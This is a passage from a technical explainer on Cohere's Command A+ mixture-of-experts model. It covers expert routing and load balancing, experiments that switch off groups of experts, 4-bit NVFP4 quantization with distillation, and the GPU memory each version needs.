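The last row of the table adds the maximum input and the maximum output. Artificial Analysis lists that total as the context window, but 150,000 tokens of contracts would still exceed the input limit that Cohere documents. On a hard question, reasoning can use up much of the output limit.

A model may use a document poorly even when it fits in the context window. Cohere's launch post names no test of long inputs, but Artificial Analysis gives Command A+ 53 percent on its test of long-context reasoning, in which a model has to combine information from sets of documents that average about 100,000 tokens. The older Command A scored 18 percent despite having twice the context window, according to Design for Online's *Cohere*, a page that reproduces benchmark results. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention design, which is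 broadly similar in both models. Command A+ also writes out reasoning steps, which probably account for a good part of the difference.

The questions are deliberately hard, so a customer who only wants to find one clause in a long contract should expect better than 53 percent. But Artificial Analysis reports that Command A+ scored only 1 percent on GDP.pdf, a newer test of demanding work on professional documents. The test gives credit only when an answer meets every requirement.

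## How each token is routed to 8 of 128 experts

In Command A+, the experts perform the feed-forward step, the half of each layer that changes each token's list of numbers separately. This step usually accounts for a large share of a transformer's parameters, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*.

In most transformers, the feed-forward step starts from the result of the attention step. Command A+ runs the two in parallel on the same list and adds both results to it. Cohere found that this gives similar quality with better throughput, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

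### One token in one layer

Each layer has its own router, which is tiny compared with the experts. It stores one list of numbers for each expert, as long as the token's own list. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives one number per expert, called a logit, which a function called the sigmoid then converts into a score between 0 and 1:

$$z_i = r_i \cdot x, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

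Here $x$ is the token's list, $r_i$ is the router's list for expert $i$, $z_i$ is the logit and $s_i$ is the score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a large positive logit gives a score close to 1. Training adjusts the router's lists along with all the other parameters, so engineers don't decide which expert handles which tokens.

The router keeps the 8 experts with the highest scores. It divides each of the 8 scores by their sum, so that the resulting weights add up to 1. Each chosen expert processes the token's list, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights, together with the output of the shared expert:

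$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}, \qquad y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

$T$ is the set of 8 chosen experts, $g_i$ is the weight of expert $i$, and $E_i(x)$ is its output. The model card, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, outlines this procedure, and the vLLM code gives the detailed steps. The code also halves $y$ if the model's settings specify an average of the shared and routed parts instead of a sum.

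An expert consists of three matrices, which are tables of parameters:

$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn the token's list into a new list. The expert passes one of these through a function called SiLU, which pushes negative numbers towards zero, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry (the $\odot$ sign). $W_{\text{down}}$ then turns the product back into a list of the original length.

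The next layer repeats this with its own router and 128 experts of its own. Over 32 layers, a token passes through 256 of the 4,096 routed experts. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128, so two tokens can easily get different combinations even when they share several experts.

### A small example

Suppose a layer has only five experts, A to E, and the router picks two. For some token, it computes these scores:

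| Expert | Logit | Sigmoid score | Chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.881 | Yes | 0.546 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.731 | Yes | 0.454 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.622 | No | – |
| D | −0.5 | 0.378 | No | – |
| E | −1.0 | 0.269 | No | – |

The weights of A and B are their scores divided by 0.881 + 0.731 = 1.612. Suppose each expert's output has just two numbers, (4, 0) for A and (2, 6) for B. The weighted sum is

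$$0.546 \times (4, 0) + 0.454 \times (2, 6) = (3.09,\ 2.72)$$

If the shared expert's output is (1, 1), the layer's feed-forward result is (4.09, 3.72). The layer doesn't run experts C, D and E for this token.

### Why sigmoid instead of softmax

Routers traditionally used softmax, the same function that turns comparisons into weights in the attention step. Softmax divides $e^{z_i}$ by the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all the experts, so raising one expert's logit lowers every other expert's score. With a sigmoid, each score depends only on that expert's own logit, so several experts, or none, can score close to 1 for the same token.

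Using a sigmoid instead of softmax changes how much each selected expert contributes, but not which experts are selected, because both functions keep the logits in the same order. If the example used softmax and then rescaled the two selected experts' scores to add up to 1, A would get a weight of 0.73 and B 0.27, instead of 0.55 and 0.45. The difference between the two methods grows with larger logits. For logits of 4 and 2, softmax gives the stronger expert 7.4 times the weight of the weaker one, while the sigmoid gives it only 1.1 times the weight, because both sigmoid scores are near their upper limit of 1. For very negative logits, the two methods give almost the same weights.

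Cohere Labs doesn't explain in its model card why the company switched. A likely reason is that independent scores suit its load-balancing method, which shifts individual experts' scores up or down.

### Keeping all the experts in use

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The router's parameters are random at the start of training, so some experts get more tokens by chance. Those experts receive more training and become more useful, and training then raises their scores further. The others rarely process anything and hardly improve, but they take up as much memory as the useful ones. *Aux loss and balancing*, documentation for the training software of Harvard's Kempner Institute, calls these neglected experts "dead parameters".

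An uneven load also wastes time. Software often spreads the experts over several GPUs, and the layer cannot finish until the busiest GPU does.

The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce along with the model's prediction errors. In the version from Google's Switch Transformer, the penalty is proportional to

$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average score the router gave it. The sum is at its lowest when both are spread evenly. The trouble is that the penalty pulls the parameters towards an even load even where an uneven one would predict text better. If it is too weak, the router collapses anyway, and if it is too strong, the model gets worse.

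Cohere instead used what its card calls "additive-bias-based load balancing". In the usual form of this method, each expert has an extra number, its bias, which the router adds to the score when it selects experts. After each training step, the software counts how many tokens each expert received and adjusts the biases:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens routed to expert $i$, $\bar{n}$ is the average over all experts, and $u$ is a small fixed step. The rule lowers an overloaded expert's bias by $u$ and raises an underused expert's bias by $u$. MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, implements this rule. The Kempner Institute's software uses a step of 0.001.

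In the example above, suppose B has been overloaded for a while and its bias has fallen to −0.10, while C's bias has risen to 0.05. For selection, B's score is now 0.731 − 0.10 = 0.631 and C's is 0.622 + 0.05 = 0.672, so the router picks A and C. The biases change gradually. With a step of 0.001, B's bias needed at least 100 training steps to fall that far.

The bias affects only which experts the router selects. After picking A and C, the router computes their weights from the original scores, 0.881 and 0.622, to get 0.586 and 0.414. Oakland University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)*, an interactive demonstration of a model from Z.ai, shows the same two-part procedure. The bias interferes less with the model's predictions than an auxiliary loss does, because it never enters the output and training does not try to minimize it.

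Cohere has not published its update rule or step size, so its version may differ in detail. The routing function in the vLLM code has "with bias" in its name, but it adds no bias and picks the experts by sigmoid score alone. Cohere may have phased the biases out before the end of training. We can't tell from the code, because it skips any stored bias it has no place for.

The model uses its experts fairly evenly. In tests at Transformer Lab, Salomone and colleagues found that about half of the experts handled 62 percent of the routing, compared with 50 percent if use were perfectly even. They used a limited set of sample texts, so the balance could differ in a customer's own work.

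### Token-choice and dropless routing

Cohere uses token-choice routing, in which the router ranks the experts separately for each token. In the alternative, expert-choice routing, each expert takes a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it. This balances the load automatically, but some tokens may get no expert. A token's experts also depend on the other tokens, including later ones, which do not exist yet when the model is writing an answer.

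With token-choice routing, the load can still be uneven in any one batch, even if the biases balance it over time. A batch of 1,600 tokens, with 8 experts per token, makes 12,800 assignments, or an average of 100 per expert. Many older systems limited how many tokens each expert could take, for example to 125. If the router sent 180 tokens to one expert, the software dropped 55 of them, and those tokens got no output from that expert.

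Cohere trained Command A+ in a "fully dropless manner", so every expert processed all the tokens that the router sent to it. No token misses an expert because of the other tokens in its batch. However, each expert's workload varies from batch to batch, so the software has to handle groups of unequal size efficiently. This is now a common choice. NVIDIA's training library also drops no tokens by default and offers dropping as an option.

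### Where the ideas came from

Almost all of this routing scheme originated outside Cohere. iCompaas' *Model architectures* traces token-choice routing to work that Noam Shazeer and colleagues published in 2017 and to two later Google systems, GShard and Switch Transformer. MegaBlocks, a system that Trevor Gale and colleagues presented in 2022, made dropless training practical.

The combination of many small experts with a shared one comes from DeepSeek. The shared expert processes every token and is meant to learn knowledge that is useful for all of them, such as basic grammar, so that the other 128 experts do not each have to learn it.

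For NVIDIA's version of the bias method, *core.transformer.moe.moe utils* refers developers to an August 2024 paper in which Lean Wang and colleagues introduced balancing without an auxiliary loss. DeepSeek then used the method in DeepSeek V3, which has 256 routed experts, 8 of them active, and one shared expert, according to jianyuh's *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). Command A+ has half as many routed experts but otherwise follows this pattern closely.

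### Where the 218 billion parameters are

Cohere's figures for total and active parameters are enough to work out roughly how many parameters are in the routed experts. Call that number $R$, in billions, and everything else $S$. All of $S$ works on every token, but only 8 of 128 routed experts do, or one in 16:

$$R + S = 218, \qquad \frac{R}{16} + S = 25$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\tfrac{15}{16}R = 193$, so $R$ is about 206 billion and $S$ about 12 billion. Cohere rounded its figures, so $R$ could be from 205 to 207 billion and $S$ from 11.6 to 12.7 billion. If we instead use the figure of 24 billion active parameters from Cohere's press release, $S$ would be about 11 billion.

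The calculation assumes that all routed experts are the same size, which the vLLM code confirms, and that Cohere counted the rest of the model as fully active, including the embedding table. The vision encoder hardly affects the result. A text-only version by Hugging Face user coder543, *command-a-plus-05-2026-gguf*, takes up 407 gibibytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 218.5 billion parameters, so the encoder is either very small or not part of Cohere's total.

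The known settings offer a rough check. If $R$ is 206 billion, each expert in each of the 32 layers has about 50 million parameters, or 16.8 million in each of its three matrices. A matrix of 8,192 by 2,048 has that many. Cohere's token lists may therefore be 8,192 numbers long, a common length in large models, although Raschka's entry for the model does not list it. Combined with the vocabulary size and the attention layout described earlier, and assuming that the model uses one vocabulary table for both input and output, that length gives the following estimate:

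| Part of the model | Parameters in total | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 206.2 billion | 12.9 billion |
| Attention | 9.1 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Vocabulary table | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Shared experts | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Routers | 0.03 billion | 0.03 billion |
| Total | 219.1 billion | 25.8 billion |

Both totals are about a billion higher than Cohere's figures, so some detail of the estimate must be slightly off, perhaps the length of the lists. The estimate is still close enough to support the conclusion that routed experts make up about 94 percent of the model but do only about half of the computation on any one token.

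### What sparsity saves

A model performs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses on a token. For Command A+, that is about 50 billion operations per token. A dense model with 218 billion parameters would need 436 billion, almost nine times as many, and the dense Command A needed about 222 billion. These counts exclude the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which using experts does not reduce.

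Sparsity saves no memory, however, and coder543's file is as large as that of a dense model with the same number of parameters.

The appeal for a developer is that extra experts cost almost no computation. If Cohere had built the model with 256 experts per layer and still used 8, it would have had 424 billion parameters and needed barely more computation per token. Many competitors have gone further in this direction, as Raschka's figures show:

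| Model | Experts per layer | Routed experts used | Shared experts | Share of parameters active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, mixture-of-experts version | 128 | 8 | 1 | 15.1% |
| Command A+ | 128 | 8 | 1 | 11.5% |
| Mistral Small (March 2026) | 128 | 4 | 1 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 4.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 896 | 16 | 2 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 3.1% |

Command A+ is one of the less sparse models of its generation. This makes some sense because Cohere wanted the model to fit on one or two GPUs. Memory was a tighter limit than compute, so Cohere had reason to use more of the stored parameters for each token.

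### The experts are mostly not subject specialists

The word "expert" suggests a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry. VentureBeat's article on the release, *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*, encouraged that idea by describing a mixture-of-experts model as one that sends each query to the experts best suited to it and leaves the rest dormant.

Each layer's router chooses 8 experts for every token, so a 500-token prompt involves 16,000 such choices. If the choices were independent and evenly spread, 50 tokens would be enough to use 96 percent of the experts in a layer. Real choices are less random, but a question about tax law will still use a large part of the model.

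The experts could still specialise more loosely, with some groups mattering mainly for code and others for Spanish. In June 2026, Salomone and colleagues tested this on Command A+ by switching off groups of experts.

The researchers first ran labelled sample texts through the model and recorded which experts the router used. For each of six types of text, they picked the 16 experts most characteristic of it and called them a family. Three families were for abilities (mathematics, code and general reasoning) and three for languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish). The researchers pre-registered the families, which meant fixing the members of each and what it was supposed to do before switching anything off, so that they could not adjust the groups afterwards to get a better result.

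To switch off a family of experts, they set its logits to minus infinity in every layer, so the router had to pick the 8 best of the remaining 112 experts. The router uses softmax according to the paper and sigmoid according to Cohere's model card, but the method works with either, because an expert with a logit of minus infinity cannot be chosen over the others.

A family counted as a module, a self-contained part with its own job, if it passed two tests:

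- Removing it had to hurt its own type of text more than removing 16 random experts did. The researchers drew about ten random groups and set the bar at their average effect plus two standard deviations.
- The worst damage to any other type of text had to be at most a third of the damage to its own. Language families were compared with other languages, and ability families with other abilities.

They applied these tests in a lenient form, which used the measured effects, and a strict form, which allowed for sampling error by using the unfavourable ends of 95 percent confidence intervals.

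They also measured damage by the model's accuracy on test questions and by how well it predicted three kinds of text: the wording of problems, the correct solutions, and ordinary passages in each language. The passages came from FLoRes-200, a standard translation collection, and from Wikipedia articles.

Prediction damage is measured in nats, the rise in the average value of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise of 0.69 nats means that this probability was typically cut in half. The main results were:

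| Family | Damage to its own type of text | Bar set by random experts | Worst damage elsewhere | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +1.80 | 0.64 | +0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | +1.29 | 0.58 | +0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | +0.63 | 0.42 | +0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Code | +0.49 | 0.08 | +0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
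| Mathematics | +0.37 | 0.15 | +0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| General reasoning | +0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict test. Without the family's 16 experts, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token in Arabic text fell from about 12 percent to 2 percent. Predictions of English text also got worse, but by less than a quarter as much in nats. The result held on both collections of text and in a rerun on the 16-bit version of the model.

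The Spanish family looked like a module on the FLoRes-200 passages. On Wikipedia text, removing it also damaged Arabic, at the limit of a third. The Spanish and Arabic families share experts 30 and 86, but the researchers did not test whether these caused the damage.

For mathematics, the result depended on the measurement. When the researchers counted correct answers, removing the family lowered the score by 16 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The second drop was far more than a third of the first. When they instead measured how well the model predicted correct solutions, the damage to general reasoning seemed small enough to pass, but not after they allowed for sampling error. They suggest that mathematics and general reasoning share some processing, and that this overlap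 matters only when the model has to work out an answer itself.

Code showed the opposite pattern. Removing the code family of experts had no measurable effect on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. But it damaged the prediction of problem texts by 1.29 nats, more than removing any other ability family did, and also damaged mathematics by 0.62 nats. The code experts clearly help the model process code, but nobody has yet shown that the model needs them to write working programs.

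How often the router used an expert was also a poor measure of how much the model's performance depended on it. The researchers switched off up to 32 of the experts used most across all types of text, a quarter of all the experts, and the MMLU-Pro score fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden drop. Other experts could apparently take over much of their work.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that a language with its own script and vocabulary is easier to separate than an ability such as reasoning. That fits Arabic, but Chinese also has its own script and failed both forms of the test. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot explain why Arabic is special.

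The evidence has some weaknesses. The accuracy tests used only 25 mathematics problems, 60 programming problems and 80 general questions, so the 16-point drop in mathematics was a difference of only four problems. The prediction tests used 80 to 150 items each. All tests used a single random seed, and ten random groups is a small sample for estimating the bar. The study also did not cover families for tool use, retrieval or safety, which matter more to Cohere's customers than competition mathematics.

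To check that their method could find specialised experts, the researchers ran it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller Chinese model that also uses 8 of 128 experts. Earlier work had found separate groups of experts for languages and tasks in models of this type. The researchers measured how much the groups overlapped, from 0 for no shared experts to 1 for identical groups. In Qwen3, the overlap was 0.60 between languages but only 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40, so its language and task groups were much less distinct. This check only compares which experts the router uses, and the paper reports no results from switching off experts in Qwen3. The researchers also didn't run a negative control on a model known to have no specialised groups, which would have shown how often the method finds one by mistake.

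The study may also underestimate how specialised the experts are, because it groups them by number and appears to switch off the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next, and nothing in the model's design links their roles. The test could therefore have missed a group of code specialists that have different numbers in different layers.

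Deleting the 16 Arabic experts, which hold about 26 billion parameters, would save memory for a company that works only in English, but in the study it cut the probability of the correct next token in English text by about a third. Further training might repair that damage, but the study did not include any.

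## How 4-bit numbers fit the model on one or two GPUs

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Command A+ require at least six H100s. Cohere also offers a version that fits on two because it stores the experts as 4-bit numbers and keeps the rest at 16 bits.

### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest one on a short list. A 16-bit code can distinguish 65,536 values, but a 4-bit code can distinguish only 16. In the format Cohere chose, those values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

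Most weights are much smaller than 6, so the software first divides them by a scale. It takes a block of neighbouring weights and picks the scale that turns the largest into 6. For a block of six weights in which the largest is 0.30, the scale is 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Nearest 4-bit value | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.300 | 0 |
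| 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.200 | −0.010 |
| −0.12 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.100 | +0.020 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.075 | +0.005 |
| −0.02 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.025 | −0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.010 |

Rounding changes the weight −0.12 by a sixth and turns 0.01 into 0. But the model multiplies many weights by the incoming numbers and adds up the products, so the errors partly cancel. If the incoming numbers here are 1, 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1, the sum is 0.73 with the exact weights and 0.725 with the rounded ones.

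One large weight can make the rest of its block inaccurate. If the block also contained a weight of 3.0, the scale would be 0.5. Then 0.30 and 0.21 would both become 0.25, and the other four would become zero. Smaller blocks limit how many weights are affected, but every block needs its own scale, so they take up more memory.

### Two levels of scaling in NVFP4

Cohere uses NVFP4, a format for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. In this format, 16 values share a scale, according to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). The scale is itself an 8-bit number, which covers only a limited range, so there is also a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix:

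$$s_b = \frac{\max_{i \in b} |w_i|}{6}, \qquad S = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{6 \times 448}, \qquad c_b = \text{round}_8\!\left(\frac{s_b}{S}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = q_i \, c_b \, S$$

Here $s_b$ is the ideal scale for block $b$, $S$ is the scale for the matrix, and $c_b$ is the 8-bit number stored with the block. The 4-bit value of weight $i$ is $q_i$, and $\hat{w}_i$ is the restored weight. The largest values the 4-bit and 8-bit formats can hold are 6 and 448.

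If the largest weight in the matrix is 1.2, $S$ is about 0.000446, and the block in the table has $c_b$ = 0.05 ÷ 0.000446 = 112. The 8-bit format can represent 112 exactly. Its neighbouring values are 104 and 120, so a scale that falls between two values is only a few percent off after rounding. The first weight decodes to 6 × 112 × 0.000446 = 0.30.

An older 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses one scale for every 32 values, and each scale must be a power of two. It would typically round a scale of 0.05 up to 0.0625, which would change the weight of 0.30 to 0.25.

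Sixteen 4-bit values and their 8-bit scale take up 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. The matrix scale adds almost nothing.

The A4 in W4A4 means that the software also rounds the activations, the values passed between layers, to 4 bits. Activations depend on the input, so the software has to compute their block scales while the model is running. Only their overall scale is fixed in advance, from a few sample texts (20 in the example in vLLM's *fp4 Quantization with NVFP4*). A Blackwell GPU multiplies the 4-bit weights and activations directly, applies the two block scales to each sum of 16 products, and keeps the running total at 32 bits.

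### Why reasoning models lose more

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a rounding error that changes one token can affect everything after it. Suppose quantization adds a 1 in 10,000 chance, at each token, of a mistake the model never recovers from. A 500-token answer would then go wrong 5 percent of the time, and a 20,000-token chain of reasoning 86 percent of the time. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still grows with length.

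Cohere Labs calls this an outsized "quantization tax" on reasoning models, and Nvidia's measurements are consistent with it. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 49-billion-parameter model converted to NVFP4 without further training. The model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 46.0 to 32.3, while its instruction-following score fell only from 87.5 to 86.9.

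Quantized models may also reason for longer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that one method of 3-bit compression lengthened a small model's reasoning by 32 percent. The effect was strongest in small models and on hard tests, and the researchers suspect that the extra reasoning causes some of the lost accuracy. Their 4-bit setting was harsher than Cohere's because it also compressed the KV cache.

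Cohere's *Production-Ready W4A8* (2026), published a month before the release of Command A+, describes an earlier problem with long tasks. When Cohere compressed a model for its North platform, most of the failures were in agent tasks with long inputs, often well beyond 20,000 tokens. The compression method, AWQ, measures activations on sample texts to decide how to round the weights, and the standard samples were chats of at most 2,000 tokens. Cohere replaced them with records of agent work up to 64,000 tokens long, but the results were still poor because long, repetitive tool descriptions dominated the measurements. After these descriptions were excluded, the compressed model met Cohere's standards.

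### Leaving attention at full precision

Cohere quantized only the experts in Command A+. The attention layers, KV cache and router stay at full precision, according to Salomone and colleagues.

Cohere Labs compressed only the experts to 4 bits. They hold most of the parameters, so compressing them is enough to fit the model on one B200, and their calculations limit how fast the model generates text when the context is short or medium-length. Cohere Labs left the rest of the model unchanged to limit the loss of quality, since attention and routing are probably more sensitive to rounding. The model rereads stored keys and values for every later token, so an error in the cache would affect all of those tokens. A small error in the router could replace one expert with another. Rounding an expert's weights slightly changes only one of the several outputs that the layer adds together.

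If Cohere had also stored the other 12 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each, the model would be about 17 gigabytes smaller. On two H100s, the saved memory would hold the KV caches of nearly four more full-length inputs.

### Training the compressed model to match the original

Cohere then trained the compressed model to behave like the full one, a method called quantization-aware distillation. The full-precision model is the teacher and the compressed model is the student. Both process the same text, and at each position both compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the KL divergence:

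$$L = D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{y \in V} p_T(y)\, \ln \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

$V$ is the vocabulary, and $p_T(y)$ and $p_S(y)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $y$. The loss is zero only when they agree on every token. For example, if the teacher gives three possible tokens 70, 20 and 10 percent and the student gives them 60, 30 and 10 percent, the loss is

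$$0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.108 - 0.081 + 0 = 0.027$$

During this training, the software keeps a precise copy of every weight. In the forward pass, when the student computes its probabilities, the software rounds each expert weight to a value that the 4-bit format can hold, but stores the result in an ordinary, longer format. Cohere Labs calls this "fake quantization":

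$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}_4\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

The backward pass works out how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and rounding gets in the way here. A tiny change in $w$ almost never changes $\hat{w}$, so the calculated effect on the loss is nearly always zero and training would stall. The straight-through estimator solves this by treating the rounding step as if it were not there:

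$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}}$$

In the example above, the weight −0.12 rounds to −0.10. If a more negative weight would bring the student closer to the teacher, each training step moves the precise copy a little, to −0.121, then −0.122. The student's output doesn't change until the copy passes −0.125 and rounds to −0.15, assuming the scale stays the same. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, describes recomputing the scales from the current weights at every forward pass. Cohere has not said whether it did the same.

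A developer could instead train the rounded model on correct answers, as in ordinary training. Xin and colleagues tried both methods and found that distillation worked better on models that had gone through several stages of training:

| Model and test | 16-bit | 4-bit, no further training | 4-bit, trained on answers | 4-bit, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super, 49 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
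| AceReason Nemotron, 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion, graduate-level science questions | 73.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 |

For the lower two models, training on example answers gave worse results than no further training. Both had gained much of their skill through reinforcement learning, but the example answers came wholly or partly from an earlier stage, so training on them undid some of that progress. Distillation avoids this because the student copies the finished model. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) points out that distillation also saves the developer from repeating every training stage with rounded weights.

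Distillation closed only part of the gap. On a test of long-context reasoning, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 35.9 at 16 bits, 31.3 after plain conversion and 34.3 after distillation. It is the closest parallel to Command A+ in the table because it is also a mixture-of-experts model with attention layers kept at 16 bits. Its distillation needed about 2.5 billion tokens of training text. Cohere has not published a figure for Command A+, but said in its April post that it gave more text to the abilities that compression had damaged most.

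### How many GPUs each version needs

Using the earlier estimate of 206 billion expert parameters and 12 billion others, the weights of the 4-bit version take up:

- Experts: 206 billion × 4.5 bits = 116 gigabytes
- Everything else: 12 billion × 16 bits = 24 gigabytes

The 4-bit version takes up 140 gigabytes in total, a little under a third the size of the 16-bit version. The 8-bit version, in a format called FP8, takes up about 218 gigabytes if Cohere stored every parameter in one byte, or 230 if it left everything except the experts at 16 bits.

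As a rough check on the file size, Hugging Face's listing of the Cohere Labs downloads shows 126 billion stored values in the 4-bit version. The vLLM code shows that the files pack two 4-bit weights into each byte, so 206 billion weights become 103 billion values. Adding 13 billion block scales and 12 billion other parameters gives 128 billion, close to the listed number. An exact match would require about 212 billion parameters in 4-bit form, and the files would then take up about 132 gigabytes. The true size is therefore probably between 132 and 140 gigabytes.

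Vultr's *Inference Cookbook* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for an H100 and 179 for a B200. By default, vLLM uses 90 percent of a GPU's memory for the weights, the KV cache and working data, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. The next table combines these figures with the minimums in Cohere's model card.

| Version | Weights | H100s | Memory left after weights | B200s | Memory left after weights |
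|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 436 GB | 8 | 140 GB | 4 | 208 GB |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 218 GB | 4 | 70 GB | 2 | 104 GB |
| W4A4 (4-bit) | 140 GB | 2 | 4 GB | 1 | 21 GB |

Three B200s could also hold the 16-bit weights, but serving software usually splits a model evenly over two, four or eight GPUs.

Two H100s probably have more room to spare than the 4 gigabytes calculated here, which would not hold the 4.6-gigabyte KV cache for even one full-length input. GPU memory comes in binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent bigger than the decimal ones in this calculation, so there are about 10 more gigabytes available. The files may also be up to 8 gigabytes smaller than estimated, but the software needs perhaps a few gigabytes for intermediate results. That leaves room for roughly two to four full-length inputs at once, or ten to twenty conversations of 16,000 tokens each. This might be enough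 for a small team, but users in a large department would have to queue.

Adding two more H100s would raise the nominal space for caches from 4 to 148 gigabytes, enough for about 32 full-length inputs, because all the extra memory could be used for caches. A customer who has to stay with two can limit the length of requests or try storing the cache in 8 bits, which would halve its size. Nvidia did that with Nemotron 3 Nano, but 8-bit storage would give up some of the precision that Cohere chose to protect.

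### What an H100 does with 4-bit weights

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. vLLM's *Choosing the right compression scheme* lists NVFP4 as a format for Blackwell GPUs. On older GPUs, vLLM still loads the 4-bit weights but leaves the activations at 16 bits, which a warning in its code describes as "weight-only FP4 compression". The GPU reads the 4-bit weights from memory, expands them to 16 bits and multiplies them at that precision. On two H100s, the W4A4 version therefore effectively runs as W4A16, saving the same amount of memory but without the faster 4-bit arithmetic.

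The same download can therefore give slightly different answers on an H100 and a B200. The H100 may be a little more accurate because it doesn't round the activations, although Cohere trained the experts to work with rounded ones. A bank that tests the model on rented B200s and then installs it on its own H100s should repeat the tests on the H100s.

Cohere's April post describes W4A8, a format better suited to Hopper that combines 4-bit integer weights with 8-bit activations. A Hopper GPU can multiply two 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as two 16-bit ones, but both numbers must have the same format, so the software has to convert the weights first. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so multiplying it by a given scale has only 16 possible results. Cohere's software looks these up in a small table instead of calculating them.

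Storing the scales in 8 bits initially reduced quality. In Command A, simple rounding left only four different scales, and most blocks shared one of them. Cohere added a second, 32-bit scale for each column of weights, much like the matrix scale in NVFP4. It also divided the block scales by 8, so that the product of a block scale and a 4-bit weight could not exceed the 8-bit range, and multiplied the column scales by 8 to compensate. The model then kept more than 99.5 percent of its W4A16 score on MMLU-Pro.

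This work is now part of vLLM, but the model card lists no W4A8 version of Command A+. A customer would have to make one from the 16-bit weights and would lose the benefit of Cohere's distillation, which targeted a different set of 4-bit values.

The W4A4 version requires vLLM 0.21.0 or later and version 0.9.0 or later of Cohere's melody library, which interprets the model's responses. Older GPUs can also cause problems. In early June, a user reported that the 8-bit version produced gibberish on four A100s, the generation before the H100, while the 4-bit version worked. Cohere Labs replied that it had not seen the fault on H100s or B200s. It suspected a bug in the substitute method that vLLM uses on A100s because they have no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

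### How close to lossless

Cohere called the compressed versions "near lossless" in its launch post, with "imperceptible differences in quality". VentureBeat also called the compression "nearly lossless" but cited no outside test. Cohere reports "negligible differences" on benchmarks in its model card, but neither the card nor the text of the launch post gives the three versions' scores side by side. Readers can't tell which tests Cohere ran, how large the differences were, or whether the tests included long agent tasks like those that had failed before.

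The claim is plausible for a model of this size. Xin and colleagues converted Llama Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters, to NVFP4 without any distillation. Its scores on three tests changed by a point or less, from 96.6 to 96.2 and from 75.0 to 76.0 in mathematics, and from 75.7 to 74.8 in science. Cohere did more to limit the loss, leaving attention unconverted and training the experts to compensate. But Llama Nemotron Ultra is a dense model, and the tests did not involve tools or very long inputs.

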